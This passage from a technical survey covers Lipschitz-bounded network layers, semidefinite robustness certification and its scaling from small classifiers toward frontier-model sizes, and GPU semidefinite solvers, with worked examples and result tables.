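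with every sum running over all pairs i and j. The second step uses the symmetry of M, and the third holds because uᵢ² + uⱼ² is at least 2|uᵢuⱼ|. So T − M is positive semidefinite for every W, and computing T takes one matrix multiplication and some additions. Araujo and colleagues get the same result from the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates a matrix's eigenvalues from its row sums. They call the result an SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL.

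Take W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then WᵀW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the row sums are 2 and 3, and

```
T − WᵀW  =  [  1  −1 ]
            [ −1   1 ]
```

The quadratic form of this matrix is (u₁ − u₂)², which is never negative. With zero bias and ReLU, the layer maps (x₁, x₂) to

(x₁ − relu(x₁) − ⅔relu(x₁ + x₂), x₂ − ⅔relu(x₁ + x₂))

The bound of 1 is exact, because the input (2, 1) switches both units on and gives the output (−2, −1), which has the same length. The condition on T also matters, because with T equal to the identity matrix, the inequality fails and the layer can stretch a distance by a factor of 2 + √5, or about 4.2.

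Other choices of T also work, and training can select among them. Araujo and colleagues give each unit a positive number qᵢ and weight the terms in each row sum by qⱼ/qᵢ. In the example, setting q₁ = 1 and q₂ = q gives T₁ = 1 + q and T₂ = 2 + 1/q, and T − WᵀW stays positive semidefinite for every positive q. At q = 1, T₁ and T₂ are the unweighted row sums, 2 and 3. At q ≈ 1.618, both are about 2.618, the square of W's spectral norm.

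### Orthogonal and sandwich layers

The inequality WᵀW ≼ T also gives a linear layer, WT^(−1/2)x + b, whose weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. Several designs that researchers had derived in different ways are this layer with particular choices of T.

| Choice of T | Linear layer | Residual layer, x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared spectral norm of W, times I | spectral normalization | convex potential layer |
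| I, with W restricted so that WᵀW = I | orthogonal layer | residual version of it |
| Row sums of absolute values | almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | SLL with all q equal |
| Row sums weighted by trained q | weighted version of AOL | SLL |

Any 1-Lipschitz activation can follow the linear layers, but the proof for the residual layers requires an activation whose slope lies between 0 and 1.

An orthogonal layer satisfies the inequality with equality, so it preserves the length of every difference and signals don't fade as they pass through many layers. One way to train such a layer is to use the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹. For example, B with rows (0, −2) and (2, 0) becomes a rotation by 90 degrees. Training adjusts the entries of B, and the layer stays orthogonal throughout. Luo and colleagues point out that the transform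 cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue, such as a rotation by 180 degrees. It also requires a matrix inverse, which the row-sum formula avoids.

Limiting each weight matrix separately can exclude weights that satisfy the overall Lipschitz bound. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which LipSDP proves. But each of its two weight matrices has norm √2, so a family that limits every matrix to norm 1 excludes these weights and permits only a version with half the output.

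Wang and Manchester avoid this loss with the sandwich layer:

h_out = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I

Here Ψ is diagonal with positive entries, and a version of the Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters. The proof again combines the slope restriction with a completed square. Write p = BᵀΨΔz. Then |Δh_out|² = 2|ΨΔz|² − 2|p|², and the slope restriction gives |ΨΔz|² ≤ √2 pᵀΔh_in. Together they yield

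|Δh_out|² ≤ |Δh_in|² − |Δh_in − √2p|² ≤ |Δh_in|²

The network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) fits this form exactly, with Ψ = I, B = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2, biases 0 and −1, and an A whose rows are (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Multiplying the result by the row (1, −1)/√2 gives the network's output.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Wang and Manchester prove that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP inequality for a given bound if and only if sandwich layers, with a scaling at the input and output, can represent it. The family therefore includes every network that LipSDP could have certified after training. It also excludes networks that meet the bound but that LipSDP cannot certify. For example, the network relu(x) − relu(−x) computes x, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but it is outside the family with bound 1. Other networks in the family compute the same function.

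To measure the difference, they fitted networks with eight hidden layers to a square wave, whose jumps push a network toward the steepest slope it is allowed. They then searched for the steepest slope each trained network reached. The table gives that slope as a share of the bound imposed in training.

| Bound imposed | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
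| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

With the bound set to 1, each AOL and orthogonal layer came within 1% of its own limit, but the networks as a whole reached only about three quarters of theirs. In the sandwich network, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9, yet the network stayed within the bound of 1. The test used a function of a single variable, so it shows that layers can share a bound efficiently in a favorable case, but not how well they do so in large models.

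### Systems with memory

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extended direct parameterization to systems that run over time. A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, keeps a state x and updates it at each step from an input u:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + B₁wₖ + B₂uₖ + b₁

wₖ = σ(D₁₁wₖ + C₁xₖ + D₁₂uₖ + b₂)

The output of a REN is a linear combination of x, w and u plus a bias. The loop xₖ₊₁ = ½xₖ − relu(xₖ), whose stability proof used one quadratic constraint, is a REN with A = ½, B₁ = −1, C₁ = 1 and all other parameters zero.

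The vector w appears on both sides of the equation that defines it, which explains the word "equilibrium". If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, we can compute the units one after another, each from the outputs of earlier ones. A REN can therefore contain any deep feedforward network. For other choices of D₁₁, the equation might have no solution or several, but *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) shows that the LMI for stability also guarantees exactly one solution.

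Every REN is contracting, meaning that if two runs receive the same inputs but start from different states, the gap between their states shrinks exponentially. The designer can also impose an integral quadratic constraint, such as a Lipschitz bound, on how the output sequence responds to the input sequence. A trained REN can therefore be used in a larger control loop with this constraint already known.

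The main drawback is that a computer has to solve the equation for w iteratively at every step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes D₁₁ and replaces the activation with an entire deep network φ, which must be 1-Lipschitz. This made training and inference up to ten times faster, with similar performance. The guarantee now rests on two separate conditions, one on φ, which existing 1-Lipschitz designs satisfy, and one on the linear system around it.

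With a single state and no input, the formula for the linear part is short. Choose any numbers p, r, c and β and a small positive ε, set E = ½(p² + r² + c² + β²) + ε, and use the update

xₖ₊₁ = (pr/E)xₖ + (β/E)φ(cxₖ)

Each step multiplies the gap between two runs by at most (|pr| + |βc|)/E, which is always below 1 because |pr| ≤ (p² + r²)/2 and |βc| ≤ (β² + c²)/2. If all four numbers are 1 and ε is 0.5, the update is 0.4xₖ + 0.4φ(xₖ), and the gap shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, whatever φ is. In the general formula for contraction, the matrix that has to be positive definite has two rows for each state variable, however deep φ is.

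This is a small-gain argument, so it is open to the usual objection that such arguments are conservative. Barbara and colleagues reply that training adjusts both parts together. A control engineer analyzing a finished loop often has to rescale the signals between its parts before the test succeeds, but here training can absorb the rescaling into the weights. This addresses rescaling, but a gain has no sign, so the family still excludes loops that are stable only because two effects cancel.

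Barbara and colleagues mention that φ could even be a transformer, which a REN cannot represent, as long as the transformer is 1-Lipschitz. They also note that developers of large language models already parameterize some linear state-space models to be stable so that they don't diverge on long sequences. Some versions also certify a bound from input to output, but these had not been tested at scale.

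### The argument from composition

If no layer increases the distance between two signals, no chain of such layers does either. A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers therefore has a bound of 1 at any depth, whereas LipSDP gave a bound of 1,024 for a chain of ten copies of relu(x) − relu(−x) that was certified after it was built. Each 1-Lipschitz layer has a small inequality that involves only that layer's weights, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of layers, and no matrix has to cover the whole network.

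For transformers, a further saving may matter more, because their feedforward networks apply the same weights to every token. If such a network is 1-Lipschitz for one token, it is also 1-Lipschitz for a whole text, because the squared change over the text is the sum of the squared changes for each token. One inequality on the weights therefore covers a text of any length. Most of the rows in a full LipSDP matrix for *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* would describe these repeated uses of the same weights.

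Some parts of a frontier model don't fit this scheme. Attention mixes tokens, and a router can make the output jump when it switches from one expert to another, so both need separate treatment. The residual connections of an ordinary transformer are also a problem because they add a layer's output f(x) to its input x. Even if f is 1-Lipschitz, the general bound for the sum is 2, and over 61 such steps the bound would be 2⁶¹. The residual layer of Araujo and colleagues avoids this growth by subtracting its correction and using the same matrix W on both sides of the activation.

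Once the bound for the whole network is known, certifying a classification takes almost no extra work. If the vector of class scores is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 times the size of the perturbation. If the highest score is 3.1 and the next is 1.7, no perturbation shorter than 1.4/√2, or about 0.99, can change the predicted class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state the general theorem in *Lipschitz Thinking* and stress that certification needs only the single forward pass that the user already runs to get the prediction. Araujo and colleagues compared their largest network with one that requires a separate bound for each input. On the validation images of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, their network took 8 seconds on four GPUs and the other took 41 minutes.

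### Sensitivity, correctness and fit

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change, but it doesn't make the output right. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong for similar inputs. Because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, which counts only correct predictions. This limitation applies equally to a bound that LipSDP computes after training, so it is no reason to prefer either approach. It matters less in control, where a bound on sensitivity is often what a stability proof needs. For a language model, someone would first have to explain which harms a small change in the input could cause.

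A restricted family may also fit the data less well. Requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself limit the predictions a classifier can make. Dividing all the scores of a network with Lipschitz constant 50 by 50 makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves every prediction the same, though the margins shrink by the same factor. But the restricted family may be unable to fit the data with large margins, or to represent functions that are 1-Lipschitz but have no proof of the required form.

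*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops the latter point. It proves that for ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer, ignoring biases, as semidefinite methods do, can by itself make a bound too large by a factor proportional to the number of units. In deeper networks the errors multiply. Kuang and colleagues went back to the plain product of layer norms but changed the activation so that each unit outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. As the input changes, this pair moves around a circle at a constant rate, so the unit neither stretches nor shrinks small changes. The weights can also take over the role of the biases.

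They then trained networks to compress images of handwritten digits into a few numbers and reconstruct them, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a learned measure of distance. The SLL and convex potential networks did no better than principal component analysis, a linear method, apart from a negligible gain at the largest size. The sandwich and AOL networks did worse. The cosine-sine networks had errors 12 to 24% lower than those of the linear method. So on this task, much of the poor fit came from the families with semidefinite certificates rather than from the Lipschitz bound itself.

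On digit classification, the cosine-sine networks reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten bounds tested, but test accuracy was between 98% and 99% for every method. When Kuang and colleagues combined the plain product with ordinary ReLU units, it did worse than the sandwich layer at seven of the ten bounds, so much of the advantage comes from the new activation. Both experiments used small images of digits and do not show how much accuracy built-in guarantees sacrifice on harder tasks.

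### Whether anyone is solving a semidefinite program

The two sides use the term "semidefinite certificate" differently. Those who expect certificates to stay confined to small systems mean the output of an optimization, in which a solver takes a finished network and searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable bound, as in the LipSDP program of Fazlyab and colleagues. Some would therefore object that a layer with a formula for T has nothing to do with semidefinite programming, since nobody runs a solver. Those who expect certificates to reach further mean any values that satisfy the matrix inequality, however someone found them. Araujo and colleagues describe their method as solving SDPs "analytically".

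The broader meaning is reasonable because the matrix T meets the usual definition of a certificate: it satisfies an LMI, it proves a bound, and anyone can check it by computing the eigenvalues of T − WᵀW. The theorem on sandwich layers closely links the two meanings by showing that the parameterization can produce exactly the networks LipSDP can certify for a given bound. But the broader meaning can also include too much. Spectral normalization satisfies the same inequality, so even the product of layer norms would count as a semidefinite certificate when every norm is at most 1. The claim that such certificates scale is weak unless the bounds are also useful.

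An error in the original SLL code shows why it helps to check T as a certificate. To avoid dividing by zero, the programmers added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the ratio qⱼ/qᵢ but not to qⱼ, which breaks the proof. In a layer with one unit, W = 1 and q = 10⁻⁶, this halves T, and the layer computes x − 4relu(x), which can triple the distance between two inputs. Other researchers found the mistake, and in the corrected results the largest network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 27.3% to about 21% at a perturbation size of 1. An eigenvalue test on each trained layer could have exposed the problem, provided it used the T that the code actually computed.

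Separating the two meanings resolves part of the disagreement. The practical limit of about 10,000 neurons applies to solvers that analyze a finished network, not to layers whose multipliers come from a formula. However, the formula does not help certify an existing model trained without such layers. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* was not trained within any of these families, and putting its weights into a 1-Lipschitz layer would change what the model computes. A developer who wants a certificate by construction for a frontier model has to choose the architecture before training.

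## How large the certified systems are so far

The computation needed to certify an already trained network limits how large a network can be certified. In 2018 the largest networks with semidefinite certificates had a few hundred neurons. By 2025 one method had reached about 62,000. These figures are not directly comparable, because some researchers solve the full semidefinite program, others shrink it first, and some test only networks trained to be easy to certify.

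### From 500 neurons to 20,000

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) introduced the relaxation whose unknown is a matrix of products between signals in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, and applied it to networks of any depth. The example relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) comes from their paper. They also proved that the relaxation's advantage over linear programming can grow with network size. For a network with n inputs, n hidden units and random weights of 1 or −1, the linear bound grows at least in proportion to n², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n^1.5.

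"Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples" reports tests on three classifiers of handwritten digits with 350 to 500 hidden units, allowing every pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range. One network had been trained on simulated attacks (adversarial training). For this network, the semidefinite program (SDP) certified 82% of the test images, while the linear program certified none. A gradient-based attack caused errors on 9% of the images, so no method could have certified more than another 9%. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor.

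The quadratic-constraint method of Fazlyab and colleagues scaled further by analyzing a network one module at a time. Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi (2019) reported in *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* that it could handle roughly 5,000 neurons, but that the modular approach made the bounds more conservative.

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, kept the full semidefinite program from Raghunathan's group and changed the solver. Standard solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, which Dathathri's group estimated at about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. Their solver searches only over the multipliers. If a choice of multipliers gives a matrix with a negative eigenvalue, the solver corrects the diagonal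 to remove it, which loosens the bound by a known amount. Every step produces a valid bound, so the user can stop at any time. To find the smallest eigenvalue, the solver only multiplies the matrix by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. It never stores the matrix during the search, so memory grows only in proportion to the number of activations.

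With this solver, Dathathri and colleagues certified convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they verified 87.8% of the test images for a network with about 10,000 activations, compared with 0.4% using a linear program. On CIFAR-10, they verified 39.6% for a network of the same design, compared with 5.8% using the linear program. Neither network had been trained to be easy to verify. Verifying one image could take up to three hours on a GPU.

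The bounds became looser as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, 53.0% of the images survived an attack on the smaller network, at most 13 percentage points more than the SDP verified. On a network with about 20,000 activations and 2 million parameters, 64.0% survived and the SDP verified 32.8%, a gap of 31 points. The two networks were also trained differently, so size may not explain the whole difference. But Dathathri and colleagues saw the gap widen further in preliminary tests on larger networks, and concluded that a better relaxation or a better way of solving it would be needed in addition to linear memory.

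### One multiplier per layer

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu et al., 2025) reaches larger networks by dropping most of the semidefinite program. The full program has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. The only constraint SDP-CROWN keeps on how the inputs to a layer's neurons vary together is that they lie in a ball. The program then splits into one 3-by-3 matrix per neuron, linked only by the ball's limit on the inputs' sum of squares. That limit needs a single multiplier, λ, and a formula gives everything else.

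Take the function

f(x) = −relu(x₁) − relu(x₂) − … − relu(xₙ)

for inputs in a ball of radius 1 around zero. In the box that bound propagation uses, each xᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and relu(xᵢ) is at most xᵢ/2 + ½, so

f(x) ≥ −½Σxᵢ − n/2

The ball allows a better bound. Because relu(xᵢ) equals xᵢ/2 + |xᵢ|/2, only the terms |xᵢ|/2 need a limit. For any positive λ,

|xᵢ|/2 ≤ λxᵢ²/2 + 1/(8λ)

since the right side minus the left is (λ/2)(|xᵢ| − 1/(2λ))². Add this up over all neurons and use the fact that Σxᵢ² is at most 1. The total is at most λ/2 + n/(8λ), and choosing λ = √n/2 makes it √n/2. Therefore

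f(x) ≥ −½Σxᵢ − √n/2

With 10,000 neurons, the constant term falls from 5,000 to 50. Chiu and colleagues prove that no smaller constant works with this slope when the ball is centered at zero. A deep network has one λ per layer, and gradient steps adjust each λ together with the parameters that bound propagation already uses.

Another worked example is a three-layer network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| when both inputs are positive. For inputs within distance 1 of the point (1, 1), bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2 on the output. The version with λ gives the true minimum, −√2.

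However, each layer needs its own ball, and SDP-CROWN calculates the radius by multiplying the spectral norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer. In an ordinary network that product is too large to be useful, so Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine of their test networks with a penalty on the spectral norms. Unlike Dathathri and colleagues, they therefore reached their sizes with networks prepared for certification.

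The largest network is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 74% accuracy, 2.47 million parameters and a listed 65,546 neurons. That count includes the 3,072 input values and the 10 outputs, so the network has 62,464 nonlinear units. The perturbation could have a total length of up to 8/255, equivalent to changing one color value of one pixel by 8 of its 255 steps. The table gives the share of 200 images that each method verified on this network and on two digit classifiers. The digit classifiers were tested with larger perturbations. The last row gives the share of images that survived an attack, which is an upper limit on the share any method can verify.

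| Method | Digits, 200 hidden units | Digits, 4,804 hidden units | Photographs, 62,464 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, bound propagation | 1.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN, which also splits into cases | 36% | 16% | 5% |
| BICCOS, which also adds cutting planes | 38% | 17% | 6% |
| Product of layer norms | 29% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| LipSDP on the whole network | 30.5% | 78.5% | not run |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 81.5% | 63.5% |
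| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% | not run | not run |
| Survived an attack | 54% | 84.5% | 72.5% |

On the photographs, SDP-CROWN verified ten times as many images as the best of the three bound-propagation methods. It took 73 seconds per image, compared with more than 280 for β-CROWN and BICCOS. The share of images it verified was within 9 percentage points of the upper limit set by the attack.

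The group could run the full semidefinite relaxation only on the smallest network, where the relaxation verified 53% of the images and SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%. The abstract says SDP-CROWN's tightness approaches that of computationally intensive semidefinite methods, but on this network SDP-CROWN closed only a small part of the gap between the product of norms and the full relaxation. Nobody knows how much the full relaxation would add on the largest network.

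LipSDP also gained little. On the middle network, it took 0.9 hours to verify one percentage point more than the product of norms did in a tenth of a second. A likely reason is that the training penalty leaves less slack for a multiplier search to remove.

### Networks trained without the penalty

By November 2026, some of the same researchers had removed the need for special training. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute that need to the shapes SDP-CROWN uses. Suppose a weight matrix stretches a circle of radius 1 by a factor of 10 in one direction, then rotates it by 45 degrees, producing a thin, slanted ellipse. SDP-CROWN can use only ellipses whose axes line up with the coordinates, so it encloses the slanted one in a circle of radius 10, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. Repeating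 this over several layers makes the bounds useless.

The newer method keeps the slanted shape, which brings back a dense matrix that has to be positive semidefinite. The researchers replace that requirement with a stricter one that is easier to check. After some rescaling of rows and columns, each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any matrix that passes this test is positive semidefinite, by the same row-sum argument that gives the matrix T in an SLL layer. Some valid certificates fail the test, but a GPU can run it without building the matrix.

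On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty, this raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods. Frontier models are also trained without such a penalty, so this gain matters more for them than another increase in neuron count would. Chiu, Li and colleagues put the practical limit for ordinary semidefinite verifiers at 10,000 neurons, the same figure as in 2025. Dathathri and colleagues had already exceeded that limit, but each image took hours.

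### Tighter programs on smaller networks

Other researchers have recently used the computing time to improve the program itself. A certificate for an image normally requires a separate SDP for each wrong label, which means 99 programs per image on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one. They give each wrong label j a variable βⱼ that is either 0 or 1, require the variables to add up to 1, and minimize

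(score of the correct label) − Σ βⱼ (score of label j)

The minimum occurs at the most dangerous label. If it is not negative, no perturbation in the set can make a wrong label score higher than the correct one. The SDP relaxes the condition that each βⱼ is 0 or 1, and extra inequalities recover part of the tightness this loses.

Small perturbation sets also shrink the program, because many ReLUs are always on or always off within them. A unit that is always off outputs zero, and one that is always on is a linear function of the units before it, so the program needs variables only for the units that can switch. However, removing the units that are always on creates products between distant layers, which the program has to bound more loosely.

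Boyer and colleagues got mixed results when they compared their method with the 2021 layer-based program of Batten and colleagues. That program uses a smaller matrix for each pair of neighboring layers but handles one wrong label at a time.

| Network | Combined program | Time per image | One program per label | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 layers of 100 | 25 of 96 certified | 98 minutes | 41 of 96 certified | 9 minutes |
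| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 71 of 100 certified | 84 minutes | 56 of 100 certified | 15 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139 certified | 35 minutes | not completed | 20 hours for one image |

With ten classes, the combined program was slower on both networks and certified fewer images on the smaller one. With 100 classes, it made certification feasible. The figure of 121 out of 139 comes from a test of 1,000 images, of which the network classified only 139 correctly. The test allowed each value to change by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image. The largest network whose size is clear from its name has at most 1,800 neurons.

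In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tighten the relaxation further. They write the input of each ReLU as a positive part minus a negative part. All of these parts are at least zero, so the product of any two is also at least zero. Their doubly non-negative relaxation adds the constraint that every entry of the matrix of products is at least zero.

The requirement rules out the arrangement of arrows that gave the earlier SDP its false maximum of 1 + √2 for relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂). In that arrangement, the negative parts of the two inputs are the arrows (0.207, −0.5) and (0.207, 0.5). Their inner product is about −0.207, which cannot be the product of two non-negative numbers.

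In tests on small networks with random weights and only two inputs, the tighter relaxation gave the exact answer in all but two cases. One of the main test networks had a single hidden layer of 10 neurons. Zhang and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained networks.

Size is a severe problem for this program. In a timing test on networks with k hidden layers of k neurons, the standard solver ran out of memory at k = 11, or 121 hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the large matrix with the product of two thin ones, which greatly reduced the number of unknowns and the growth in running time. But the smaller problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a merely local optimum, whose value is not a valid bound. To rule this out, they search for multipliers that prove the solution optimal. In the paper, that search is a semidefinite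 program as large as the original, so the complete procedure does not yet scale.

### The record beside a frontier model

Bound propagation without any semidefinite part already runs on wider layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, ran it on a network with over a billion parameters and 262,144 hidden units in one layer, a fifth as many units as DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for one token. Splitting the work between two GPUs cut peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The experiment measured memory and did not test whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful. On deeper networks, the same way of splitting the work loosened some bounds by more than 700 because it used cruder estimates for the intermediate layers.

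The table below lists the semidefinite results so far. Its last column divides DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1,311,744 nonlinear units per token by the number of neurons in each system. For a text of 1,000 tokens, these ratios are a thousand times larger. Where a neuron count is missing or does not apply, the column compares parameter counts instead, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total of 1.6 trillion.

The largest *SDP-CROWN* network has 1/21 as many units as DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for a token, but only about 1/650,000 as many parameters. The parameter count has little effect on the size of the semidefinite program, but it is a better guide than the unit count to what a network could have learned.

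The certified properties also differ. A Lipschitz bound covers every input, while a certificate that a label cannot change holds only around one image. The feedback-loop example is the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues, which has two hidden layers of 32 units. The attention certificates cover single heads of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A head is one of the parallel units that mix information between tokens, and it has no hidden neurons. The 1-Lipschitz entry is LipNeXt, an image classifier with one to two billion parameters and weight matrices that are orthogonal by design.

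| System | Property proved | Neurons | Parameters | Method | Year | Frontier model is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum loop, Yin and colleagues | return to rest from a stated region | 64 | about 1,100 | solved in full | 2020 | 20,000 times |
| Toy network, Zhang and colleagues | bound on the output | 100 | about 1,100 | solved in full, with non-negative products | 2026 | 13,000 times |
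| Digit classifier, Raghunathan and colleagues | label cannot change | 500 | 0.4 million | solved in full | 2018 | 2,600 times |
| Digit classifier, LipSDP run by Chiu and colleagues | Lipschitz bound | 4,804 | 0.17 million | solved in full | 2025 | 270 times |
| Photo classifier, Dathathri and colleagues | label cannot change | about 20,000 | 2 million | full program, stopped early | 2020 | 66 times |
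| Modular analysis, Fazlyab and colleagues | output stays in a stated set | about 5,000 | not stated | split into modules | 2019 | 260 times |
| Digit classifier, Boyer and colleagues | label cannot change | at most 1,800 | under 0.5 million | split by layer, fixed units removed | 2026 | at least 730 times |
| Photo classifier, Chiu and colleagues | label cannot change | 62,464 | 2.47 million | reduced to one multiplier per layer | 2025 | 21 times |
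| Single attention head of GPT-2 | bound on the change in the head's output | none | about 0.2 million | split, one head at a time | 2019 (model) | 8 million times, by parameters |
| 1-Lipschitz classifier, LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound of 1 | not stated | 1 to 2 billion | by construction | 2026 | 800 to 1,600 times, by parameters |

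## Whether solvers and hardware can close the gap

Semidefinite solvers already handle matrices far larger than those of any certified network. In 2024, a solver running on one GPU finished a program with 170 million rows in under three minutes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by comparison, uses about 1.3 million nonlinear units for a token. The 2024 record doesn't show that solvers can certify a model of this size, because the program came from graph theory. A network's program has a different structure, and a solution must meet a higher standard to serve as a proof.

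### Interior-point and first-order methods

Interior-point methods are the usual choice for accurate solutions. They solve a system of linear equations at every step, and the size of that system determines how much time and memory they need. In the verification program of Raghunathan's group, the unknown is a matrix of products with about n²/2 different entries for n neurons. With one equation per entry, the system has about n⁴/4 coefficients, and factoring it takes on the order of n⁶ operations. The system is symmetric, so only half the coefficients need to be stored, which takes n⁴ bytes at 8 bytes each. For 10,000 neurons that is 10 petabytes, which matches the estimate by Dathathri's group.

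LipSDP takes less computation because its unknowns are the bound and one multiplier per neuron. In principle, each step takes on the order of n³ operations and n² memory. But when Wang and colleagues ran LipSDP with the interior-point solver Mosek on a server with 528 gigabytes of memory, the solver ran out of memory on a matrix with 4,021 rows. A dense matrix of that size fills only 0.13 gigabytes, so general-purpose software probably causes some of the difficulty.

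GPUs don't help much with matrix factorization. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, timed three operations on matrices from 383 benchmark problems. For sparse matrix-vector multiplication, the GPU's advantage over a CPU grew with problem size. The advantage was smaller and varied with the matrix's structure for one of the factorizations that interior-point methods use, and there was little or no advantage on average for a related factorization.

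First-order methods avoid factorizations by following gradients, which they can compute by multiplying matrices and vectors. Wang and colleagues reformulated LipSDP for these methods in a program called LipDiff. It replaces the requirement that the matrix be negative semidefinite with a penalty proportional to the matrix's largest eigenvalue whenever that eigenvalue is positive. The Lanczos algorithm estimates the eigenvalue from repeated matrix-vector products. The search starts from multipliers that give the product of layer norms as the bound, so the user can stop at any time with a bound at least that tight.

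| Network | Rows in the matrix | Product of norms | LipSDP with Mosek | LipDiff | LipDiff time | LipDiff memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 29 seconds | 0.12 GB |
| Digits, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 3 minutes | 2.6 GB |
| Photographs, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 46 minutes | 60 GB |

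The bound depends heavily on the starting point. When started from random multipliers, the same procedure reached 1,732 on the photograph network, about 49 times worse than the product of norms.

Wang and colleagues describe LipDiff's memory use as roughly linear in the size of the constraint, which is true if size means the number of entries in the matrix. From the first network to the third, the number of rows grew 22-fold and memory grew about 500-fold, close to the square of the growth in rows. This is partly because LipDiff also keeps the original constraint to compute the exact eigenvalue. Running time grew 97-fold, roughly as the number of rows to the power 1.5, but the group tuned the number of steps separately for each network.

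### Thin factors and the GPU records

Low-rank solvers save memory by replacing the matrix of products X with FFᵀ and storing only F, which has n rows but only k columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, because vᵀFFᵀv is the squared length of Fᵀv. Barvinok and Pataki proved that, under mild conditions, a program with m constraints has an optimal solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m. About √(2m) columns are therefore enough to represent an optimal solution, and many programs need far fewer.

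But the problem in F is no longer convex, so a solver can settle at a point that isn't optimal. Ding, Lu and Yang (2025) proved in *New Understandings and Computation on Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming* that gradient descent quickly finds the best answer to their method's subproblems if it starts close to the solution and the multipliers are nearly right. They also constructed examples in which this fails without such a start. Many solvers therefore check the smallest eigenvalue of a second matrix, built from the multipliers. If that eigenvalue is negative, its eigenvector gives a direction that improves the solution, and the solver adds the eigenvector to F as a new column.

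*Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the 170-million-row record, which the solver cuLoRADS set on the semidefinite relaxation of Max-Cut. The run took 158 seconds on one Nvidia H100. Storing a full matrix of that size would take 233 petabytes. On problems with about 10 million rows, cuLoRADS took between 10 seconds and a minute, while an earlier solver took 30 to 50 hours to reach a much less accurate answer.

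Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025), in *cuHALLaR*, tested their solver on matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a large, low-rank table. It solved a program with 8 million rows and 320 million constraints in 142 seconds, to a relative precision of 10⁻⁵, on an Nvidia H200. The solution had rank 3, so F held 24 million numbers instead of the full matrix's 64 trillion. cuLoRADS had already solved a matrix completion program of the same size in 86 seconds, and one with 20 million rows in 443 seconds. But on smaller programs, with both solvers running on the same type of chip, cuHALLaR was 2 to 160 times faster.

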